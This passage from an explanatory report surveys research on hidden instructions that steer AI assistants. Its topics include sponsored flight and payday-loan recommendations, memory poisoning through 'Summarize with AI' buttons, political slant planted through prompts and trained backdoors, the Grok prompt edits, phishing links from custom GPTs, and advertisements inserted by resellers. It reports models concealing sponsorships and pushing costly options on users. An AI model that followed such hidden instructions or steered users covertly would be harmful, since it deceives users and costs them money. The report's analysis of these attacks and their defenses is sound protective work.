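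A recent model can also resist. Linjun Li (2026), in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*, bluntly instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to push one of two options covertly, by fabrication and pressure if necessary. The model recommended the option it was told to push in 14.8% of replies and the rival in 30.4%, and made no clear choice in the rest. It may have recognized the instruction as manipulative and leaned the other way, though Li did not test this. But when other model calls first restated the aim in acceptable terms, the final advice leaned slightly toward the option being pushed. A real commercial instruction would probably sound more like an ordinary sales policy than Li's did.

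### "Sponsored" labels

Telling shoppers which products are sponsored, the obvious remedy, did not clearly reduce how often they chose those products in the bookshop experiment. Participants in the labeled version read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, then saw "Sponsored" beside each of those books. They chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels roughly doubled the detection score, so participants learned something from them but mostly did not act on it.

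Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers took the "Sponsored" label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. If the chatbot says a novel is perfect for someone who loves slow-burning mysteries, a shopper cannot learn from the label that the chatbot would have found a reason to recommend it to almost anyone.

Experiments outside shopping fit this explanation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. An "AI-generated" label made practically no difference to how far their attitudes shifted. When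 participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the average shift fell from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3.

This disclosure may work less well for products than for policies, and people may get used to it. Users of a customized application also normally lack this information. A dishonest builder has no reason to publish the instructions, so the platform would have to require builders to do so.

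### Sponsored flights

The bookshop chatbots were explicitly told to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a suggestion instead. The paper is about chatbot companies that sell advertisements, but its setup applies to any builder with an undisclosed sponsor. A travel assistant's system prompt suggested that it prioritize certain airlines. The model then had to recommend either an unsponsored flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

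Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the suggestion made no significant difference. Telling the model to serve only the customer made many models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but it had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1, which then often recommended that flight over 90% of the time.

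In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that had no sponsorship deal, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu, Liu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, but the models often left out information. On average, when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they omitted the price 21% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time, an omission users could catch only if they already knew about the deal. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models most likely to recommend the cheaper flight in the first test, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored flight.

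Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. In this version the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, so a traveler who followed the advice would pay $500 to $1,000 more. That is a much larger loss than buying the wrong e-book, though both teams measured recommendations, not purchases.

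The exact percentages depend on which AI model Maier and colleagues used to judge which flight each reply recommended. For the same replies from the ten downloadable models, the average was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with a second judge and 71% with a third. The finding that models often favor the sponsor holds with all three judges, but small differences between models may not mean much.

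The steering also depended on how wealthy the user seemed, even though the sponsorship instruction was always present and did not mention wealth. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. When Maier and colleagues varied the user's stated wealth in a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials to someone with $500 and in 88% to 93% to someone with $200,000. Raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. A tester who posed as a customer with little money could easily underestimate how often other customers get the expensive recommendation.

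### The payday-loan test

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested a product that would probably hurt the user. They told a general-purpose assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, where this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user then described serious money problems. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60%.

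In the replication, the ten downloadable models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also have counted as promotion. After reading 30 random replies, they estimated the rate of this error at below 2%.

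This shopping test comes closest to a backdoor with a topic trigger, because people set off the promotion by saying they are short of money. It still belongs with the always-on cases, because the instruction openly covered the whole application and neither team checked whether the lenders also came up in conversations about other subjects.

Steering a user to a bad loan could do far more damage than steering them to an expensive flight, because a borrower who cannot repay may have to take out another loan. The people harmed would also have little money to absorb the loss. Users can easily see the recommendation, but someone who urgently needs cash may not recognize it as bad advice, particularly from an assistant that has been helpful before.

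### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that a traveler could add to the question about flights. The figures are the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
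| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a comparison table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. For GPT-4o, it reduced them from 45% to zero, while a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer reduced them to 26%. A user who knows to ask for the table can therefore do more to prevent them than a builder who adds that instruction.

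A plain request to disregard the sponsors worked well, although a similar defense did almost nothing against the word trigger on GPT-3.5 in the 2024 experiments on false labels. One likely reason is that the flight assistant's instructions only suggested favoring certain airlines, whereas the label rules were firm commands. A strict instruction to push the sponsor might be harder to override this way, but Maier and colleagues did not test one.

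The table may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The most effective request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked nearly as well without a table. The rule suited this test because the flights differed mainly in price. No such rule exists for choosing a novel, and the cheapest acceptable laptop or insurance policy is often a bad buy. A neutral table would still help with those choices by putting the facts side by side, but these experiments did not measure how much.

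The table can only include options the model has. In the flight test, the conversation included the complete list. If a shopping application searches a catalog itself and the search leaves out cheaper rivals, the model could produce a neutral table that is still missing those products. The user would only find out by checking another shop or asking a different assistant.

Payday loans are a harder case. Maier and colleagues tested the four requests only on flights, and they argue that comparison shopping does not help someone in financial distress who acts on the recommendation right away. A table of payday lenders might show which is cheapest when the user would be better off without any of them. The researchers conclude that the only protection left is to train models to refuse such promotions. The result for Claude 4.5 Opus suggests that this is possible.

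### Companies that plant recommendations in memory

Outsiders can also steer an assistant that an honest company built. Many assistants save facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary. The request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

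Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different examples from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Some had probably used freely available tools that generate buttons with such links. The OECD's AI-written entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50.

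These instructions are planted in memory, not in a builder's system prompt. They have no deliberate trigger, although a stored recommendation would mostly matter when the user later asks about a related product.

Microsoft's finding is good evidence that legitimate companies are willing to try this, but not that the attempts work. The researchers counted links and did not report how many people clicked them, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier. The report describes a company that commits millions to the wrong supplier and a small business that collapses after bad investment advice, but both stories are hypothetical.

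Other studies cover parts of what Microsoft did not measure. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers got ChatGPT and Claude to save a planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts each. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) found that relevant memories changed how often AI agents cited certain news outlets by about 35 percentage points, while an irrelevant memory about houseplants had no detectable effect. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing records to argue that people visit brands they had not engaged with before after an assistant names them, though it observed ordinary behavior without planted memories. Together these results make it plausible that a planted recommendation could lead to a sale, but none of the studies followed one from the button to the purchase.

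A planted memory is easier for the user to find than a hidden system prompt. Most assistants have a settings page that lists what they have saved, and Microsoft advises users to check it and delete entries they don't recognize. But someone who clicked a summary button weeks ago has little reason to look there, and deleting the entry won't reverse purchases they have already made.

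## Slanting sentiment and political opinion

A hidden instruction can also change what an assistant tells users about a politician, a company or a public issue. The assistant answers normally on other subjects, but on the targeted one its tone becomes warmer or colder, or it picks different facts. Asked about a senator's record, it might list three bills that failed and leave out two that passed. As with slanted shopping advice, everything on the list could be true, but here the user has no price or test result to check it against.

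### The same instruction in the prompt and in the weights

An early measurement of this payload comes from research on trained backdoors. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model, Alpaca 7B, to be negative about one topic and normal about everything else. The "virtual prompt" is an instruction that the trained model follows although nobody has typed it. To make the training examples, they had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, answer questions about the topic with the instruction attached, then deleted the instruction and kept the questions and answers. These 520 examples made up 1% of the training data.

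For comparison, they also tested models without the backdoor, adding the same instruction to use a subtly more negative tone toward the topic to each question. This is close to what a dishonest builder would do, except that the instruction came with the question instead of in a system prompt. The table shows the share of answers to 200 test questions per topic that ChatGPT, as the judge, rated as negative.

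| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no instruction | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca, instruction in the prompt | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca, trained backdoor | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| text-davinci-003, no instruction | 0.5% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| text-davinci-003, instruction in the prompt | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

On Alpaca, training worked much better than the written instruction, probably because the model was poor at following it. On the stronger model, the instruction alone had about the same effect as Alpaca's trained backdoor. A builder with access to a capable model would therefore gain little from training except better concealment, unless the model refuses the instruction.

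The model's attitude to abortion changed least. Yan and colleagues suggest that its earlier training had included much more text about abortion than about OpenAI, a newer subject, so its attitude to OpenAI was easier to override. The order of the three topics fits this explanation, but three topics are little evidence. In the other direction, training Alpaca to be positive about abortion still raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%.

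Some questions also leave little room for a slant. A model can hardly be negative when the user asks whom Biden served under as vice president, or asks for a list of his achievements. This may be why adding training examples beyond 1% did not increase the share of negative answers.

GPT-4 rated the quality of answers about Biden at 7.3 out of 10 for the normal model and 5.3 for the backdoored one, while ratings on general questions barely changed. But when the researchers read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. Answers on related topics were nearly unaffected, so a tester who asked about a different politician would probably miss the bias.

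### Single conversations with a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether slanted answers change readers' minds. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 chatbot that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. The slant was always on. Participants could ask whatever they liked and sent about five messages on average.

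In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further in its direction as Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no extra effect, apparently because the neutral one already moved people that way.

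In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

When asked directly, 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot said it was biased, which is not much better than guessing. Those who recognized the bias seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, but the evidence for this is weak because the groups were small and people may have noticed the bias because the chatbot had pushed them harder.

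The slanted chatbots used roughly the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such framing alone can shift opinions. Three chatbots gave 336 people the same accurate facts about US defense spending, but one framed them to favor a cut and another to favor an increase. Participants who used a slanted chatbot shifted toward the position it favored, compared with those who used the neutral one.

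A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favored an increase. A builder who doesn't know users' politics could therefore push some of them away from the intended view. Resistance may have been more common than this, because 178 of the 514 recruits did not complete the study, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

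A slanted AI assistant can shift people's opinions without having a conversation with them. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarizes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested slanted endings for their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

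### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it, but users of an ordinary assistant may never bring it up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it in daily life. After four weeks, they added a hidden instruction for 1,422 of them, telling the assistant to argue briefly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. This instruction is a prompt-level backdoor triggered by a topic, while the slants described above were always on.

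Eight weeks of the hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is very little compared with how much people's opinions normally differ. Another group used an unmodified assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction would have shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

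The trigger rarely came up, even though Velez and colleagues had picked a subject related to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, but only about 3.4% of the group's conversations contained one. Narrower subjects would have come up even less often. Abortion featured in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%.

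Rarity explains only part of the small effect. The instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings received over twice as many arguments, but their opinions did not shift further.

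A hidden slant had more effect when people discussed its subject at length. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media, and secretly instructed the assistant to be positive in some conversations and balanced in others. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

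This matters for customized applications because their builders can choose the audience. In an application presented as a voter guide, almost every user would raise politics, and many would want a long answer. The social media test is probably better evidence for that case than the eight-week result, although people who seek out political advice may have firmer opinions.

### Noticing the slant and resisting it

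Users in the eight-week experiment noticed the slant a little. On five-point scales, they rated the assistant 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people with the unmodified version did. They trusted it as much and used it about as often, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages don't show how many people realized that basic income was the subject. The consent form had also told participants that they might see persuasive information, a warning real users would not get.

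A warning can help people who haven't noticed any slant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a model set up to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that language models can be told to persuade and may present facts selectively. The notice cut the change in opinion by about half, and also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similar reduction when they showed people the chatbot's actual instructions.

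It is unclear why this worked when the warning and "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment had no clear effect. People may be more willing to defend a political view than a preference between two novels they haven't read.

Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 people. Telling participants that the model was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective. If a platform put a warning on every application, it would probably make honest applications less persuasive too.

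### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, users caught a political change to a real system prompt within hours. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reports that someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which the country's government strongly denies, when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service.

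xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits a New York Times reporter, Aric Toler, with first documenting the behavior, on the day of the change. The replies appeared to have stopped by the next day.

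Users could see that something was wrong even if they knew nothing about South Africa, because the subject had no place in an answer about baseball. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and got the same kind of reply. She noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although chatbot answers usually vary, and concluded that somebody had added a fixed response that came up more often than intended. If she was right, the response was meant to appear only under certain conditions but also appeared outside them. Because the replies were public, users could also see that other users were getting them.

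A rule that changed only answers about South Africa would have avoided most of this attention. An earlier change to Grok was narrower. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt had briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Users can therefore still discover a narrow rule if it concerns famous people whom many of them ask about. A rule about a local candidate or a small company would get far less scrutiny.

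### Why one conversation is not enough

A user can learn little from a single answer. With text-davinci-003, 11.5% of answers about abortion were negative without the instruction and 34% were negative with it. Someone who gets one negative answer can't tell which version produced it, and most answers from the slanted version weren't negative. Over 20 questions, a tester would expect about two negative answers from the normal version and seven from the slanted one. The difference would be easier to see with questions about Biden, where the tester would expect about zero and nine. In either case, the tester has to suspect the right topic and know how the model would normally answer.

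The New York Times made this kind of comparison for Grok by putting 41 political questions to the model under successive versions of its system prompt, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that, by July 11, 2025, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. A user who asked only one of these questions would have had no earlier answer to compare with the one they received.

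The test was possible because xAI had published the old prompts, but the published record was incomplete. When the company blamed part of its system prompt for antisemitic replies in July, the software developer Simon Willison found that the text was missing from the published history. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed xAI and Anthropic as publishing their chatbots' prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. Anthropic's published updates don't cover its developer interface, which other companies use to build applications. The platform that hosts a custom GPT can check for a slant more easily than any user can, because it can run the same questions with and without the builder's instructions.

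## Inserting links and advertisements

An inserted advertisement or link is visible in a single answer, whereas detecting a political slant can take dozens. Users can still overlook the insertion, because assistants without hidden instructions also name products and link to websites.

A builder can have a recipe assistant slip in a sentence that recommends one brand of flour. A builder who earns commission from a shop might prefer a link to that shop. A thief would want a link to a fraudulent page, behind text that looks trustworthy. These payloads look similar in an answer but need different things from the user before they do harm:

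| Payload | What the user sees | What must happen before the user is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional sentence | A product or brand name in the answer | The user reads it, believes it and buys something worse or more expensive |
| Link to a real site the builder favors | A working link to a genuine business | The user clicks, then buys there or relies on one-sided information |
| Link to a fraudulent page | Link text that names a trusted company or service | The user clicks, overlooks the wrong address and enters a password or card number |

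A fraudulent link requires the most steps from the user, so it will probably fool fewer people per thousand answers than a promotional sentence will influence. The user can also notice the fraud at each step, since the browser shows the page's address after the click and a password manager normally won't fill in a saved password on the wrong site. But people who fall for the link lose much more than people swayed by the promotion. A thief with the password can lock the owner out of the account and try the same password elsewhere, while someone who bought overpriced flour can switch brands the next time.

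### The weather assistant and the IT helper

In January 2024, about two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, Tao and colleagues built one as a demonstration, a weather assistant with instructions to include malicious links in its answers. The link text did not reveal the destination, so a user who only wanted a forecast could end up on a page that asked for personal data. Because people open a weather assistant to ask about the weather, the instruction was in effect always on.

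In another version, the assistant added keywords to the user's question before sending it to Bing, so that the search returned a site of the attacker's choosing. The chat page showed only the first part of the query, which was the user's own question. Users would find this harder to notice than a strange link, because both the search and the result would look ordinary. Tao and colleagues recommend showing users the full query and the full web address. They also point out that an outsider could exploit a legitimate assistant in a similar way, by learning how it rewords searches and building a malicious page to match.

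The other demonstration, which involved a password, comes from *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (Antebi, Azulay and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a GPT called "General IT Expert". When a user asked it for help logging in to Discord, a chat service, it replied with a link labelled "Discord Login Support" to an address resembling that of the real login page. The address printed in the paper begins with Discord's real domain, so the researchers may have used a harmless stand-in.

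The same link would be much more dangerous in the IT helper than in the weather assistant, because someone who asks for help logging in expects to type a password on the next page. A login form after a weather forecast would seem odd. Neither team recruited users, so the demonstrations show that a GPT could deliver such links but not how many people would fall for them.

Antebi and colleagues tried two ways of detecting their seven malicious GPTs. They first gave ChatGPT transcripts of the conversations and asked it to find security problems. It flagged all of them except the information-theft attacks, which include the Discord link. It probably missed these because a transcript contains only the link, while the evidence of fraud is on the linked page. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the GPTs' instructions, files and connection settings, and it identified every attack.

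The second check is for the platform to run, since users normally have only the transcript. Its perfect score comes from seven GPTs with fairly obvious attacks. The researchers do not report testing it on honest GPTs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. OpenAI also had some defenses at the time. Some attacks failed or led to the GPT's removal, but the researchers got past many of the defenses.

### Advertisements added by a reseller

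Companies that resell access to a model can also add hidden instructions. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (Guo, Tang and Huang, 2025) describes websites that buy access to models such as ChatGPT and Gemini in bulk and resell it cheaply. When a user types a question on one of these sites, the reseller's server can add an instruction and a list of promotional material, then forward everything to the model company as if the user had written it. The server can also edit the reply on its way back. A hacker who takes over an honest reseller's server can do the same.

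In the notation used earlier, an honest reseller obtains f_θ(p_s ⊕ q), the model's response to the system prompt and the user's question. A dishonest one obtains

f_θ(p_s ⊕ a ⊕ q)

where a is the added text. Here p_s belongs to the model company, so the attacker has no control over the system prompt. But a arrives as part of the user's message, and the model has no reliable way to tell which words the user typed.

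Guo and colleagues call this an advertisement embedding attack, and they demonstrated it on Gemini 2.5. When asked for investment advice, the normal model suggested low-cost index funds, while the manipulated one sent the user to a gambling site. When asked about losing weight, the manipulated model told the user to buy a sponsor's pills. It also named Tokyo as the capital of Australia, because the attacker's list can contain false facts as well as advertisements. Many users would notice that mistake, but someone who knows little about investing might not recognize the bad advice.

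The added instruction applied only to questions related to the attacker's list, and the model was to answer others as usual. This makes it a prompt-level backdoor with a topic trigger, although it sits outside the system prompt. All six published examples used questions on the list, so they do not test whether the model treats other questions differently.

The paper also gives no success rate for this attack. Its figure of "almost 100%" comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers retrained three downloadable models (Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3) on material that included falsified history and hate speech. The retraining took an hour on one consumer graphics card. The result can't be used to estimate how often added text would work on Gemini.

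Guo and colleagues say they first noticed the problem when they saw people in underground markets distributing models altered to increase traffic to gambling sites. This would be important evidence of real use, but they give it only one sentence, with no count of models, sites or visitors. For support, they cite a 2023 article about hiding a tampered model on a download site to spread fake news. They also describe altered models, so their observation isn't evidence that resellers add text to requests.

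As a defense, they propose putting a self-inspection instruction before the user's question. It tells the model to give it the highest priority and to ignore any instructions in the surrounding text to promote products or distort facts. They say this works against resellers but is useless against altered models, though they report no trials or before-and-after figures. Maier and colleagues' flight experiments provide better evidence for a similar request, since asking models to disregard sponsors prevented most sponsored recommendations.

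That request reached the model unchanged, though. A dishonest reseller could delete the user's defensive sentence or insert the advertisement into the model's answer afterwards. The model company could put the defense in its own system prompt, where the reseller can't remove it, but this wouldn't stop the reseller from editing the reply. Users can avoid the problem more reliably by going to the model company directly. The company also has a reason to care, since people who see a hateful or fraudulent answer labeled "ChatGPT" will probably blame OpenAI before they think of the reseller.

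### How many people notice an advertisement

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful user study of hidden advertisements. In it, 179 people used a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. One group got ordinary answers. For a second group, an always-on instruction made the chatbot work products related to the conversation into its answers. A third group got these advertisements along with a "Sponsored" button that opened an explanation. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

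The advertised products came up an average of 7.87 times per conversation. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer realized they were advertising. Even with the "Sponsored" button, 49.15% did not notice any advertisements. One participant thought Marvel was mentioned in their story because it was relevant. Others mistook the advertising links for references, which made the answers look better researched.

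With GPT-4o, participants rated answers with unlabeled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. Each group had only about 30 people, so the difference may not be reliable. Still, it fits with the comments about references and suggests that an advertisement can sometimes raise a user's trust in the application. The advertising instructions lowered the models' scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so users would not notice the instructions through a general drop in quality.

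These figures may overstate how many people would notice a careful builder's advertisements. The researchers put one in every answer that was even remotely relevant to the product, and they expect less frequent advertisements to be harder to identify. On the other hand, people in 2024 had seen little advertising in chatbots and may be more suspicious now.

Only seven participants clicked on any link. At that rate, about 390 of 10,000 users would click on a fraudulent link. If a tenth of them entered a password (a figure I have assumed for illustration), the attacker would get 39 passwords. The click rate would probably be much higher for the IT helper, whose user has just asked where to log in.

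Far more people followed up on the advertisements by asking the chatbot about them. Of the roughly 120 participants who got advertisements, 27 asked about an advertised product, for example whether it was affordable. The builder's hidden instruction also shapes the chatbot's answers to these questions.

When the researchers revealed the advertising, participants called it manipulative and intrusive. Some had already told the chatbot to stop mentioning a product. GPT-4o tended to follow these requests over the instruction to advertise, while GPT-3.5 struggled to stop advertising. Users who notice the advertisements may therefore be able to stop them by asking, at least if the hidden instruction doesn't forbid the chatbot from complying.

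The position of an advertisement also affects how people receive it. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same advertisement before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it in 258 conversations. People compared the versions in pairs, making 18,576 judgments. They tended to like an answer less when the advertisement was easier to notice. A "Sponsored" label shifted their preference toward having the advertisement at the end.

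The participants knew that each answer contained an advertisement, so the study does not measure how many would have noticed it without being told. It does suggest that a builder who wants satisfied users has a reason to make advertisements inconspicuous. A platform could not easily use AI to predict these reactions. Ai and colleagues tested eight leading models as judges, and even the most consistent changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions appeared in the opposite order.

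### Openly labeled advertisements

Chatbot companies now also sell advertisements openly. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the major services and finds that, unlike hidden advertising, they generally use clearly labeled sponsored units. Google can show advertisements above and below its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of advertisements and unrequested product placements. The paper identifies no publicly documented service that runs an open auction for sponsored content inside the text of an answer.

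OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on February 9, 2026, for adults on its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the advertisements carry a "sponsored" label, stay visually separate from the answer and do not influence it. The company matches them to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. Advertisers receive totals for views and clicks but cannot read conversations. Users can dismiss an advertisement, see why they got it and turn off personalization. Free users can also opt out of advertisements in return for fewer daily messages.

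The test's rules barred advertisements near sensitive topics such as health or politics. That ban would probably have covered the diet pills that Guo and colleagues describe, but a dishonest builder can target people who ask about their health.

Unlike a hidden instruction, an advertisement doesn't have to be part of the model's instructions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that searches for suitable advertisements while another writes the reply. A language model helps choose the advertisement, but the user still gets an answer if the advertising system fails. With a hidden instruction, the same model writes the answer and the advertisement together, so the user can't separate them. OpenAI says its answers are independent of the advertisements, but users have no simple way to check this.

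OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported on August 31 that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. By October 21, ChatGPT's advertising service was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Individual users may still see few advertisements. *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they appeared on 4.47% of US queries, with one per answer.

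The format of the advertisements is also changing. In February, Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) called the small sponsored box at the bottom of the chat harmless enough, but noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add other formats. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced larger visual advertisements, with examples that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), drawing on Reuters, adds that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some US advertisers in September. If sponsors can influence what these agents write, the label will no longer separate the advertisement from the answer, and the agents could resemble the persuasive bookshop chatbots that Salvi and colleagues tested.

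Labeled advertising could also make hidden advertising harder to recognize. Users who get used to seeing advertisements in a marked box may assume that nobody paid for the rest of the answer, which would help a builder who hides a promotion there. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

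## Writing insecure or malicious code

A person who reads an advertisement can still decide whether to act on it, but people who ask an assistant for code often run it without reading every line. The computer also executes the lines they skipped, so malicious code can act long after the conversation has ended and harm people who never used the assistant.

### How code can be harmful

Code can do its job and still have a weakness that an outsider can exploit. Suppose a developer asks for a login page. The page takes the name a visitor types and pastes it into a command that looks up that customer in a database. If the code doesn't keep the name separate from the command, a visitor can type extra commands into the name box, and the database will run them. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. Another common weakness is the buffer overflow, in which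 a program sets aside room for, say, 20 characters and doesn't check whether the visitor typed more. The excess spills into neighboring memory, where it can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Both programs may work for years before anyone attacks them, because honest visitors just type their names.

Code can also do damage as soon as it runs, for example by deleting files. This requires no outside attacker, and the first person harmed is usually the one who asked for the code.

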